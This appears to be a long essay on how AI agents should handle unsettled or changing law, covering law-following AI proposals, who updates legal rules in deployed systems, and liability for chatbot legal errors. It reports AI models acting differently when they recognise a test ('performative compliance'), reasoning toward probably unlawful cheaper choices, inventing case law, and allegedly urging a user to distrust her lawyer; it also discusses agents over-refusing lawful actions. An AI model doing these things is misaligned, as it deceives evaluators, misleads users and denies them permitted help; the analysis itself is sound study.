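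Obeying the strictest plausible reading of the law avoids most penalties, but it means giving up things that may be lawful. Sometimes no reading is strictest. In 2025, for example, an official's AI agent might have violated the Constitution by refusing a newborn a passport, or the President's order by issuing one.

The agent could also weigh the probability of each outcome against its cost, or stop and ask a person.

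### One lease under four rules

Suppose a northern appeal court has held that the invented one-month limit on deposits covers furnished flats, and a southern appeal court has held that it doesn't. The country's supreme court will decide next year. A landlord in the south has an AI agent draft a lease for a furnished flat at 1,000 euros a month, and the agent can set the deposit at one month's rent or three.

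A smaller deposit gives the landlord less security. Assume a 10 percent chance that the tenant leaves owing 2,000 euros more than the smaller deposit covers, which makes an expected loss of 200 euros. The larger deposit costs the landlord nothing if the supreme court sides with the southern court. If it sides with the northern court, she has to pay a penalty, F. The larger deposit has the lower expected cost only if

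q × F < 200

where q is the probability that the supreme court sides with the northern court. The last four columns show the deposit, in months' rent, that each rule would choose.

| q | Penalty | Expected penalty | Binding court | Prediction | Strictest reading | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | €4,000 | €1,200 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | €200 | €60 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 70% | €4,000 | €2,800 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
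| 70% | €200 | €140 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

No two rules give the same answer in all four rows. With a penalty of 4,000 euros, weighing costs favours the smaller deposit unless q is below 5 percent, even though the southern court currently allows the larger one.

The last row shows a weakness in weighing costs. The larger deposit is probably unlawful, but it still has the lower expected cost because the penalty is small. Some models in Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment seemed to reason the same way. The calculation also leaves out the tenant, who would have to pay another 2,000 euros. If an unlawful deposit causes her harm equivalent to 100 euros, the expected cost rises to 0.7 × 300 = 210 euros, and the smaller deposit becomes the better choice.

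Asking a lawyer may not be worth the fee. In the first row, the agent would choose the smaller deposit, at an expected cost of 200 euros. Someone who knew the future ruling would choose the larger deposit in the 70 percent of cases where it is lawful, reducing the expected cost to 60 euros. A perfect forecast is therefore worth 140 euros, and a lawyer's advice is worth less because no lawyer can predict the ruling perfectly. Asking the landlord costs almost nothing, and she may know that the tenant is reliable or prefer to avoid a dispute.

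When one agent drafts 1,000 such leases, a single legal opinion costs very little per lease. But if the agent chooses the larger deposit every time and the northern reading prevails, all the landlords lose and owe a total of 4 million euros. Separate lawyers would probably have given different advice, so fewer landlords would have made the same mistake.

For this lease, an AI adviser should state the southern court's rule, the split between courts and the pending case. An AI agent could reasonably weigh costs, including the tenant's costs, as long as a person approves any choice that is more likely than not to be unlawful.

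### What supporters of law-following AI propose

Some lawyers have proposed designing AI agents that refuse to break the law, an approach called law-following AI. They accept that the law is sometimes unclear. An agent that relied on its own reading might reach conclusions that hardly any lawyer shares, and acting on them could undermine the legal order. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide, because this ties its decisions to a human authority.

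They also point out limits to prediction. Some rules that bind the US government will probably never come before a court. An agent must also ignore illegitimate ways of winning, such as hiding evidence, bribing a judge or persuading the President to grant a pardon. These might change the outcome of a case, but they don't make the conduct legal. Similarly, federal judges who have to predict how a state's highest court would rule can't base the prediction on a judge's willingness to take bribes.

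More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) summarise the discussions in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, without claiming a consensus. They describe predicting judgments as useful but incomplete, because legal decisions also need reasons that people can contest. One technique presented at the workshop, the argument graph, links a conclusion to the arguments behind it. For the furnished flat, such a graph could show the exact step where the two courts disagree.

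A developer would also have to choose a method of interpretation. A textualist goes mainly by a statute's words, while a purposivist also asks what the legislature wanted to achieve. If the act says "any dwelling", a textualist agent would probably apply the limit to furnished flats. A purposivist agent might consider whether parliament meant to protect the landlord's furniture as well as the tenant's savings.

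Workshop participants also discussed the danger of "perfect enforcement". An agent that automatically obeys every rule could give force to rules that officials rarely apply and that legislators never expected them to apply strictly. An agent that always followed the strictest reading would go further, because it would also obey restrictions that the courts may eventually reject. The proposal's supporters doubt that agents should avoid every action that may be unlawful, partly because some disobedience may be necessary for the law to develop.

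*MITE* shows how hard this is to put into practice. In Mitchell's view, the Illinois statute was still law when MITE published its offer. An agent that obeyed every existing statute would have refused to publish the offer, and the injunction MITE had won would have been useless to it. A better design would have the agent explain the risk of later penalties, then let it act within the terms of the injunction if the client decides to go ahead.

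Another worry is that a single trial judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. The supporters suggest sending disputes about the law governing these agents to panels of trial judges picked at random from around the country. *CASA* limits whom a court order protects, but it doesn't solve this problem, because millions of agents could still change their predictions after the same ruling.

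O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that agents would be much less efficient if they had to consult a lawyer about every legal question. The proceedings published by Lawfare mention "algorithmic resignation", in which an organisation leaves some decisions to people, depending on factors such as the system's uncertainty and the user's expertise. But a system that has learned crude statistical patterns might refuse a man's request and grant the same request from a woman, which could amount to unlawful discrimination.

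### Testing whether a model recognises unsettled law

Most of the legal tests described earlier allow only one correct answer, which can penalise a model for reporting real uncertainty. In the study of chatbots on the AI Act, for example, the AI judge rejected answers of "not necessarily". A test of unsettled law should give credit for mentioning a split or a pending appeal. It should also include settled questions, so that a model can't score well by expressing doubt about everything.

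The citizenship order would make a good test of whether a model's answers change when the law does. On 1 May 2025, courts had blocked the order for everyone. On 28 June, the injunctions protected only the plaintiffs, and lower courts still had to decide how far that protection extended. By 1 July 2026, the Supreme Court had held the order unlawful.

A separate test is whether a model's stated confidence is calibrated. If it gives a 70 percent chance of reversal for many appeals, about 70 percent of those appeals should end in reversal. The Brier score measures the accuracy of such forecasts as the average of

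(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the court reversed and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose courts reverse 70 of 100 decisions. A model that gives every appeal a 100 percent chance of reversal scores 0.30. One that gives every appeal a 70 percent chance scores 0.21 and is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish strong appeals from weak ones. A third model gives 60 of the appeals a 90 percent chance, and 54 of those succeed. It gives the other 40 a 40 percent chance, and 16 succeed. This model is also perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.15 because it separates the likelier reversals from the rest. The landlord's agent would need forecasts like the third model's to estimate q. The test would have to use appeals decided after the model's training cutoff and prevent the model from looking up the results.

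An AI system may well be overconfident about unsettled law. *Large Legal Fictions* found that the older models it tested could not always detect when they were inventing case law. Models also learn from judgments, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that judges often leave out part of the reasoning behind their decisions. A close case can therefore look easier in the published opinion than it was.

Vague standards such as "reasonable care" need a different comparison, because a later ruling may never settle the exact question. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study that compared how models and human jurors judged whether failing to take a precaution was negligent. Both gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, although most legal scholars favour the opposite. A model that weighs these factors as jurors do might predict a jury's verdict quite well and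 still give advice that many scholars would reject.

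## Who decides which legal rules a deployed system follows?

In the lease example above, the country's supreme court will decide next year whether the one-month limit on deposits covers furnished flats. If the court rules that it does, the landlord's AI agent will still write deposits of three months' rent into new leases until someone gives it the ruling. That could be the company that trained the model, the firm that sells the leasing software, the landlord herself, or a government office that publishes judgments in a form the agent can read. Any of them could be late, misread the ruling, or add a rule that no court has made.

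### Law as the standard for AI behaviour

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that an AI agent should serve the person it works for but refuse to break a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". They worry most about government use, because a human official may refuse an unlawful order but an agent built only to obey would carry it out, and immunity rules often shield the state from lawsuits afterwards. They want the law to impose duties on the agents themselves and to require tests before agents take on sensitive government work. They are unsure how much to require of private companies in advance.

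Developers could instead train agents to follow ethical values, but someone has to choose the values. In early 2024, Google tried to make its Gemini image generator's pictures more diverse. The system then drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw a white couple, though it drew couples of other races. Critics thought these results reflected the political views of the company's staff. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law, though imperfect, has more legitimacy in a republic than any other single source of values. Elected representatives make it, independent courts interpret it, and people agree far more about what counts as a source of law than about ethics.

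*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "legal alignment" for the wider field, which also borrows lawyers' methods of interpretation and concepts such as the duty of loyalty. According to this survey, which O'Keefe co-wrote, another advantage of law is that the standard an AI system has to meet updates "automatically" when legislatures amend or repeal statutes or courts reinterpret them.

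### What does not update by itself

That claim is true of the law but not of the system. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that building frequent legal changes into AI systems is technically challenging, and that developers will have to keep both the legal materials and the tests up to date.

Before the supreme court's ruling can affect the landlord's next lease, someone must decide that the agent should follow tenancy law at all. O'Keefe and colleagues think that requiring AI agents to obey every law may be too burdensome, and they care much more about agents obeying laws against murder than laws against jaywalking. Someone must then interpret the ruling, for example by deciding whether it covers a furnished room in the landlord's own home. Finally, someone must add that interpretation to the training data, the system prompt, a filter or a database.

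Parliament's legitimacy extends only to the text it passed. When a software firm condenses a ruling into two lines of a system prompt, an unelected company decides what to leave out. Aligning a system to law therefore narrows the choices that private companies make, but still leaves them many.

### Is law easier to follow than values?

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts the legal part of the proposal, arguing that the law could treat AI agents similarly to Spanish investment funds and British unit trusts. These already bear duties, hold separate assets and answer to a regulator without being legal persons.

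O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason why aligning an agent with law should be easier than aligning it with values. Either way, developers have to make the agent act on a rule reliably, and researchers have found that some capable models behave well when they recognise a test and differently otherwise. An agent could learn to look lawful under evaluation, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance".

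It is also unclear whether the agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter might obey the one-month limit on deposits but add a non-refundable "key fee" of two months' rent. One that follows the spirit needs the purposivist approach described earlier. Hernandez Delgado argues that this approach takes moral and social judgement, so someone still has to choose which values the agent applies.

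Supporters concede much of this. O'Keefe and colleagues say that agents will not follow the law by default and that current training methods can't guarantee it. They mainly claim that law is the more legitimate standard. They also begin to make a technical case by saying that people can check a legal argument more easily than a moral one. If so, developers could give more consistent feedback in training and write clearer tests, but it remains to be shown that this makes agents more reliable.

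For questions about the letter and spirit of the law, Kolt and colleagues suggest training systems in accepted legal reasoning, including rules against absurd readings and frivolous claims. These methods limit judgement without removing it, so Hernandez Delgado seems right that values still affect the system's decisions. Values also affect human judges' decisions, but a higher court can correct a judge. Whether anyone can correct an AI agent depends on who controls it.

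### Who holds the power now

In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called the programmer a "creator of universes for which he alone is the lawgiver". Kolt argues in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) that programmers are beginning to give up that authority to agents that pursue complex goals on their own. But for now, AI companies hold much of it.

A provider shapes its models' behavior mainly through training and a published document that sets out how they should behave. According to Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, requires models to comply with applicable laws and ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Anthropic's first constitution for its Claude models, from 2023, included principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The 2026 revision does not incorporate such texts, but it is meant to give more guidance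 on what to do when values conflict.

A phrase such as "applicable laws" doesn't specify which country's laws apply, as of what date, or who settles disputes over their meaning. The provider decides these points in training, largely out of public view. Kolt and colleagues therefore want outsiders to have a right to see the behaviour documents and system prompts that companies actually use, with trade secrets removed if necessary.

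The deployer writes the system prompt and chooses the legal database. If the leasing firm buys a database without the southern court's decisions, it has chosen the northern rule for its customers, perhaps without noticing. The landlord, as the user, has little control over the rule, but she supplies the facts that determine which rule applies, such as the address of the flat and the date of payment.

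The state can regulate everyone else's use of AI, but it also uses AI itself, so the same government may write a rule, interpret it and configure the system that applies it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact".

### Copies that no one can recall

Developers that publish a model's weights, such as DeepSeek and Meta, can release a corrected version, but they can't change or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Whoever runs a copy can give it access to current law without changing its weights, by connecting it to a database that records the date of each rule. They can also disconnect the database or train the model to stop refusing requests.

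Any pressure on such copies has to come from outside. O'Keefe and colleagues mention penalties for knowingly possessing an agent that doesn't follow the law, government agents that refuse to deal with uncertified ones, and chips that run only certified agents. They also warn that strict limits on possession could create risks. Certificates would have to expire, because a test passed in 2026 doesn't show that an agent follows the law of 2028. Neither the chips nor the government agents' refusal would stop someone from running a copy on an older computer just to get advice.

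### Five ways to assign the decision

The table compares five arrangements for deciding what the current rule is. The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Who decides | Speed | Legitimacy | Accountability | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Hours for a filter, months for a new model | A private company applies public law | To regulators and customers, but much of the process is secret | Favouring readings that suit the company, for all users at once |
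| Deployer | Minutes for a system prompt | Also private, but closer to local rules | To customers, who know whom to complain to | Leaving out rules that cost money |
| Official feed | Minutes to days | High for statutes and judgments, low for a ministry's opinions | To courts and voters | Presenting the government's opinion as law |
| Independent body | Weeks or months | Depends on its statute and on who appoints its members | Through published reasons and appeals | Pressure from government or industry |
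| Model's own reading | Immediate | None beyond that of the law it reads | Hard to trace or correct | Users talking it into a convenient reading |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme built around an independent registry that links each AI system to an identified person or company. When an agent acts, software checks the act against machine-readable legal terms. These can include a "legal context clause", which applies the legislation and judgments in force at the time of the act. The researchers argue that controls written by the deployer alone can limit what an agent can access but can't establish whose authority it acts under.

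Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation and the governance of the registry among their open questions. The clause would also have to handle claims governed by older law.

A registry's independence is also hard to guarantee. Caputo explains that since the US Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, Congress can no longer protect the leaders of expert agencies from removal by the president. So a president could probably dismiss the head of a federal registry for refusing to enter the president's reading of a statute.

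### A ministry demands compliance

Suppose a statute requires organisers to register a public assembly 48 hours in advance. Five days before a protest against the government, the interior ministry announces that inviting people before registering is also an offence. It demands that AI systems stop writing such invitations immediately. Many lawyers think the ministry is wrong, and no court has ruled on the question. A student then asks her university's chatbot to write a flyer for the protest.

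If the provider decides, it can block such flyers across the country within hours. It has good reason to, since the ministry may fine it for helping, while a student who can't get a flyer has no obvious way to appeal. If the provider rejects the demand, it may protect the student, but a company, perhaps a foreign one, will have overruled a government.

Deployers would make different decisions. One university might ask its lawyers and let the chatbot explain the dispute, while another might block the flyers because it fears for its public funding. Students would then get unequal treatment, but the ministry would have to pressure hundreds of institutions instead of one company.

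If an official feed has a single category for rules in force, the ministry's reading enters it as law, and every connected system refuses within minutes. If each entry is labelled with its source, such as a statute, a judgment or a ministry's announcement, the chatbot can tell the student what the ministry claims and that no court has confirmed it. The label takes little work to add, and the ministry shouldn't be able to change it.

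An independent body could examine the ministry's reading of the law properly, but probably not in five days, so its rule for what systems do in the meantime would decide the matter in practice. If systems have to refuse until the body reaches a decision, the ministry can win by announcing a new reading shortly before each protest.

A model that relies on its own reading of the statute might conclude that it covers assemblies but not invitations, and write the flyer. Another model might refuse. Letting models rely on their own readings would also let an agent dismiss a valid tax law, so it makes a poor general rule. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might develop, that military AI systems could stay out of a genuinely ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave it to the human military. That could work for an agent that the police ask to draw up arrest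 lists, because an officer then has to take responsibility. It doesn't work for the student's chatbot, because refusing to help is what the ministry demanded.

The ministry might also run an agent itself, for example to fine the organisers. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, and usually delegates this power to the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a statute requiring the government's AI agents to refuse unlawful orders would intrude on that power, and leave the question open.

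It is probably safest for the official feed to supply statutes and judgments, label everything else by source, and leave disputed readings to the courts. Providers and deployers would still have to install the changes. The model would use its own reading of the law to detect conflicts and warn the user, but not to resolve them.

A system that obeys every law would be dangerous under a government that passes monstrous ones. Kolt and colleagues hold that a well-aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. They find other cases harder, such as a tax that burdens a politically powerless minority, and they warn that systems that choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law. International human rights could serve as a limit, but someone would have to decide that they should.

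### When an update needs a legal process

An update can change how a system treats people, so it may itself need approval. After a "substantial modification", the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's high-risk requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system has reached the market or entered use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. A deployer that makes such a change to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

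Suppose a new law forbids employers to ask applicants about their previous salary. A company that sells a recruitment tool can probably load the new text without a new assessment if it planned for legal updates in the original one. Replacing the underlying model is riskier, because the new model may also rank applicants differently. Using the tool to select employees for dismissal would change its purpose.

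The boundary is harder to find for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can change its behaviour in use, for example by storing memories or responding to feedback, without anyone installing an update. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, had published no guidance on such changes. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts. One company may also provide the model, a second the agent built on it, and a third may deploy the agent. A routine update by the model's provider can then change a system that the other two are responsible for.

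In the United States, agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule change, consider comments and give reasons before adopting it. Caputo cites a limit on fine particles in the air, where changing one number took three years and drew 700,000 comments. A new version of an AI system could change a rule overnight. If an agency uses software to screen disability claims and a new version applies "unable to work" more narrowly, claimants face a stricter rule that the agency never proposed.

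Caputo therefore suggests a "material-model-change trigger", which would specify when an update amounts to amending the rule a system applies and so requires a legal process. Agencies would also keep a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. An agency could look for hidden changes by running the old and new versions on the same past claims, since the results should match if the law hasn't changed. A 1 percent difference across 500,000 claims would affect 5,000 people.

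Reviewing updates before they are applied can also keep old law in use. If a legislature raises a benefit from 1 July and the review lasts until October, the agency will pay the wrong amount for three months. Updates that only copy an enacted figure could be applied immediately and reviewed afterwards, while those that depend on interpretation would still be reviewed first.

Hernandez Delgado proposes that regulators review an agent again after any material retraining, much as an investment fund needs approval for major changes. Like the European and American triggers, this one depends on a change to the system, so none of these reviews takes place if only the law changes.

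### Agents that act across borders

The function V(p, f, k) from earlier takes the provision p as given, but an agent that works across borders must first find the right country's provision. Suppose the landlord lives in a neighbouring country that has no limit on deposits, and her agent runs on servers in a third. Courts generally decide disputes about a flat's lease under the law of the place where the flat is, so the one-month limit still applies. An agent that infers the country from her laptop's location will find no limit and ask for three months' rent.

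Kolt and colleagues list the places that could determine which country's law applies, including where the system operates, where its servers are, where the developer, deployer or user is, and where the affected people are. Software can identify the country from location data, information about the user or deployer, and contracts that name a governing law, then look up that country's law in a database. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose which of these places counts. A rule based on server location is easy to automate but also easy to abuse, because a company could move its servers to the country with the most convenient law.

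A single task may fall under the laws of more than one country. If a start-up in Munich uses an AI agent to hire a designer in California, European data protection law may govern how the company handles her application, while Californian labour law may govern her working hours.

Sometimes two applicable laws contradict each other. Hernandez Delgado raises this as an objection to treating law as a stable stand-in for society's values. Following the stricter law everywhere would be simple, but it would let the most restrictive government set the rules for everyone. For example, under the interior ministry's reading, a student abroad couldn't get a flyer either. If one country requires a disclosure that another forbids, the agent can't determine which law to break, even from a perfectly current database. The agent should stop before it acts and tell the person it works for which two rules conflict.

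## Who is liable when AI advice rests on superseded law?

Suppose a country gives workers three years to sue for unpaid wages, and its parliament cuts this to two years for wages due on or after 1 January 2024. An employer fails to pay a warehouse worker 8,000 euros due on 1 March 2024, so she has until 1 March 2026 to sue. In January 2026 her lawyer uses a legal research product to check the deadline. The product runs on another company's model, which learned the old rule, so it gives the limit as three years. The lawyer files the claim in September, and the court dismisses it as too late.

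The worker has a good claim against her lawyer. The lawyer may try to recover the money from the vendor of the research product, but the contract will probably prevent this. If she had asked a chatbot herself, she would have to sue whoever ran it or the company that trained the model. No court appears to have made a developer pay for outdated legal advice.

| Defendant | Usual claim | What the claimant must prove | Main defence |
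|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Professional negligence, by the client | The lawyer did not check with reasonable care, and a claim filed in time would have succeeded | The claim was worthless or already too late |
| Vendor | Breach of contract or misleading advertising, by the lawyer | The product fell short of what the vendor promised | The contract caps liability and tells the lawyer to check |
| Company or agency with a public chatbot | Negligent misrepresentation, by the user | A duty of care, a careless false statement, reasonable reliance and a loss | A disclaimer made reliance unreasonable |
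| Provider of the model | Negligence, by the user | The same, even if the user never dealt with the provider | No duty of care for purely financial loss |

### The lawyer

To win against her lawyer, the worker has to show that she would have won against her employer. If the employer went bankrupt in 2025, the missed deadline may have cost her nothing. If she first consulted the lawyer in April 2026, the correct deadline had already passed, so the wrong answer made no difference. When the outcome of the lost case was uncertain, English courts can award a share of its value, so a 70 percent chance of winning would be worth 5,600 euros. American courts usually award the full value if the client would probably have won, and nothing otherwise.

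The lawyer can't shift the blame to the software. In Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) explained how existing professional duties, such as competence and honesty towards courts, apply to generative AI (GAI). ABA opinions guide state regulators and courts but do not bind them. According to the opinion, as quoted by the legal data vendor Vaquill AI (2026), how much checking a lawyer must do "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". It is reasonable to expect a lawyer to spend a few minutes looking up the current statute when missing a deadline would end the case.

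The lawyer must also read the transitional clause, which keeps the three-year limit for wages due in December 2023. Applying the new limit to those wages in January 2026 would be recency bias and just as negligent, because the lawyer would turn away a client who had eleven months left to sue.

A client may also bring a chatbot's advice to the lawyer. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times describes a divorced business owner whose chatbot told him he would easily get his support payments reduced. He persuaded a lawyer to follow the chatbot's strategy, and the court rejected the request about a year later. He blamed the lawyer and changed firms. The chatbot's mistake concerned his finances, not the date of a rule, but a lawyer who adopts a client's chatbot advice without checking it runs the same risk when that advice relies on an outdated deadline.

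### Invented cases and repealed rules

Courts can also penalise lawyers directly. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers submitted at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and at first insisted that they were real. The judge ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. Penalties have since become heavier. According to Vaquill AI, a federal appeals court in *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026) fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. In *Farris* (April 2026), the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a tool made for lawyers, and the court warned that errors remain a risk with such tools. These penalties do not compensate clients who have lost claims.

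A repealed rule is harder to catch than an invented case because the source is real. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A quotation of the old three-year deadline could pass a superficial check of this kind.

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a lawyer cite superseded law in a serious argument for changing the law, including an argument for reviving an overruled precedent. It is wrong, however, to present that precedent as current. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025), a federal court in Oregon took a similar view of what misleads a judge. According to Vaquill AI, the court held that deleting invented cases from a brief did not correct it when the statements of law they had supported remained.

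Damien Charlotin's public database *AI Hallucination Cases* collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. The total rose from 1,455 on 17 May 2026 to 2,184 on 10 October. Vaquill AI counted 1,492 decisions from the United States, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

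The database counts outdated law separately, under the label "Outdated Advice", with "Repealed Law" as a subcategory. One version of Charlotin's database lists 50 decisions from 4 to 17 November 2025, of which two have this label and 39 involve something fabricated. One of the two is a Quebec tribunal case in which a person without a lawyer had also misquoted a legal rule. The other is *Lewis v. Eagle County*, in which a Colorado federal court imposed a $3,000 fine and later $25,000 in costs. The lawyer in that case had also cited four invented cases and misrepresented four others, so it is unclear how much of the money, if any, was for the repealed law.

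Two in 50 is not a total for the database or an error rate. A judge who can't find a cited case will suspect AI, but may think a lawyer who cites last year's deadline was merely careless, and that decision would then never enter the database. Downloading the whole database and searching for the label would give a fuller count, but it would still miss those cases.

### The vendor

The lawyer in the example could argue that the research product did not do what its vendor had promised. *Legal RAG Hallucinations* quotes an advertisement for Lexis+ AI that promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". That wording would not help the lawyer here, because a linked citation to a repealed section can still be genuine.

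A promise that the product is up to date would be more useful. According to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Casetext, CoCounsel's original developer, advertised that the product answered from a "comprehensive, up-to-date database". If the database lacked the amendment, the promise was false. But if the database had the new text and the model answered from what it learned in training, the vendor could say that its database was up to date, and the dispute would be about whether the product answered from it.

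LLRX also reports that Lexis later promised only to reduce hallucinations. Contracts for professional software commonly cap the vendor's liability and make the user responsible for checking the results. A lawyer who skipped that check would struggle to recover much more than the subscription fee.

Evidence may also be a problem. By Vaquill AI's count, the database entries for 466 of the 587 US decisions involving lawyers describe the AI tool only as "implied" or "unidentified". A lawyer who wants to blame a product needs a saved copy of the answer, with its date and, ideally, the model version.

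### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on wrong advice from a chatbot concerns an airline's refund policy. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that said travellers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

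In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online, mostly allowed Moffatt's claim for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal member found that all five elements of the claim were met. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as its customer. Its chatbot gave him inaccurate information, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to prevent that. Moffatt reasonably relied on the information, and would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. His damages were C$650.88, the difference between what he paid and the reduced fare. With interest and fees, the airline had to pay C$812.02.

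Air Canada had three main defences:

- It was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.
- The correct rule was available on another page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.
- Its contract terms excluded liability. The airline did not submit those terms, so the defence failed for lack of evidence.

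The decision only partly helps the warehouse worker. Customers have good reason to trust an airline's website about refunds because the airline sets the policy and knows it best, whereas Parliament sets the deadline for suing and anyone can look it up. American courts have also traditionally treated a statement about the law as an opinion on which a stranger may not ordinarily rely, with exceptions for speakers who claim special expertise. Her case would be stronger against a company that advertised its chatbot as a guide to employment law than against a shop whose chatbot happened to answer her question.

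The *Moffatt* ruling also has limited authority. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. An employee represented the airline, and the tribunal never had to decide whether a clear disclaimer would have changed the result.

An older English case, *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), suggests that a disclaimer might protect an AI provider. An advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's careless reference for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords accepted that speakers can be liable for financial loss caused by their careless words if they take responsibility for them. But the agency lost its case because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". Parliament has since restricted unreasonable disclaimers, and a warning in small print carries less weight if the rest of the page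 invites people to rely on the answers.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners check the city's rules. The news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and told landlords they could refuse tenants with federal housing vouchers. It also told businesses they could refuse cash, although a 2020 city law requires them to accept it.

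The answer about cash was correct before 2020, so the chatbot may have relied on outdated law. But the journalists did not establish the cause of the error, and a model from 2023 was probably trained on text about the new rule. The chatbot may have failed to find that rule.

Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, had mentioned the Air Canada case at a panel discussion and said, "That can't happen to government," according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). After the tests, the city improved some answers and told users not to treat them as legal or professional advice. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken the chatbot down, a decision that City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) attributes to Mayor Zohran Mamdani.

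Nobody seems to have sued over the chatbot's answers. A shop owner who refused cash and paid a fine could have tried to sue the city for misrepresentation. The disclaimer would have counted against her, though it is hard to reconcile with a service meant to explain the rules. She would also have faced the special protections many governments have against claims for careless advice.

### The company that trained the model

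Many people who rely on a chatbot have no lawyer or vendor to sue. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18 percent of court filings by people representing themselves.

In the main American test case, an insurer is suing OpenAI over legal help that ChatGPT gave the insurer's opponent. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer in January 2024 and gave up any further claims. A year later, her lawyer told her that she could not reopen the case. According to the complaint, ChatGPT encouraged her to distrust the lawyer, and she dismissed him and used ChatGPT to write dozens of court filings, one of which cited an invented case. The insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026), filed the suit in March 2026, accusing OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, abusing the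 legal process and practising law without a licence. It is seeking $10.3 million and an order to stop ChatGPT from providing legal services, according to The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance's U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026).

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT predicts text and can't have the knowledge or intent that interference with a contract requires. Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and is responsible for its product. The insurer has also submitted OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, which describes OpenAI's agents as deliberately pursuing a goal. The court had not ruled by 9 October 2026.

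The claim about practising law also has a weakness. Nippon Life sued OpenAI under an old Illinois statute on unlicensed individuals, but Kalish considers the obvious fit to be a 1917 Illinois statute that prohibits corporations from providing legal services.

Even if Nippon Life wins, the warehouse worker would gain little. That case concerns harm to an opponent and depends partly on intent, while she would be a user complaining of carelessness. Her main obstacle would be the rule that a speaker is seldom liable for careless words that cause only financial loss to someone with whom the speaker has no special relationship. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a suit over medical advice by a pastor who says he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He does not face that obstacle in the same form, because he claims a physical injury.

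A provider can also cite its terms of use in its defence. The Japan News reports that in October 2025 OpenAI prohibited using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. That defence would be weaker if the chatbot readily gave such advice anyway.

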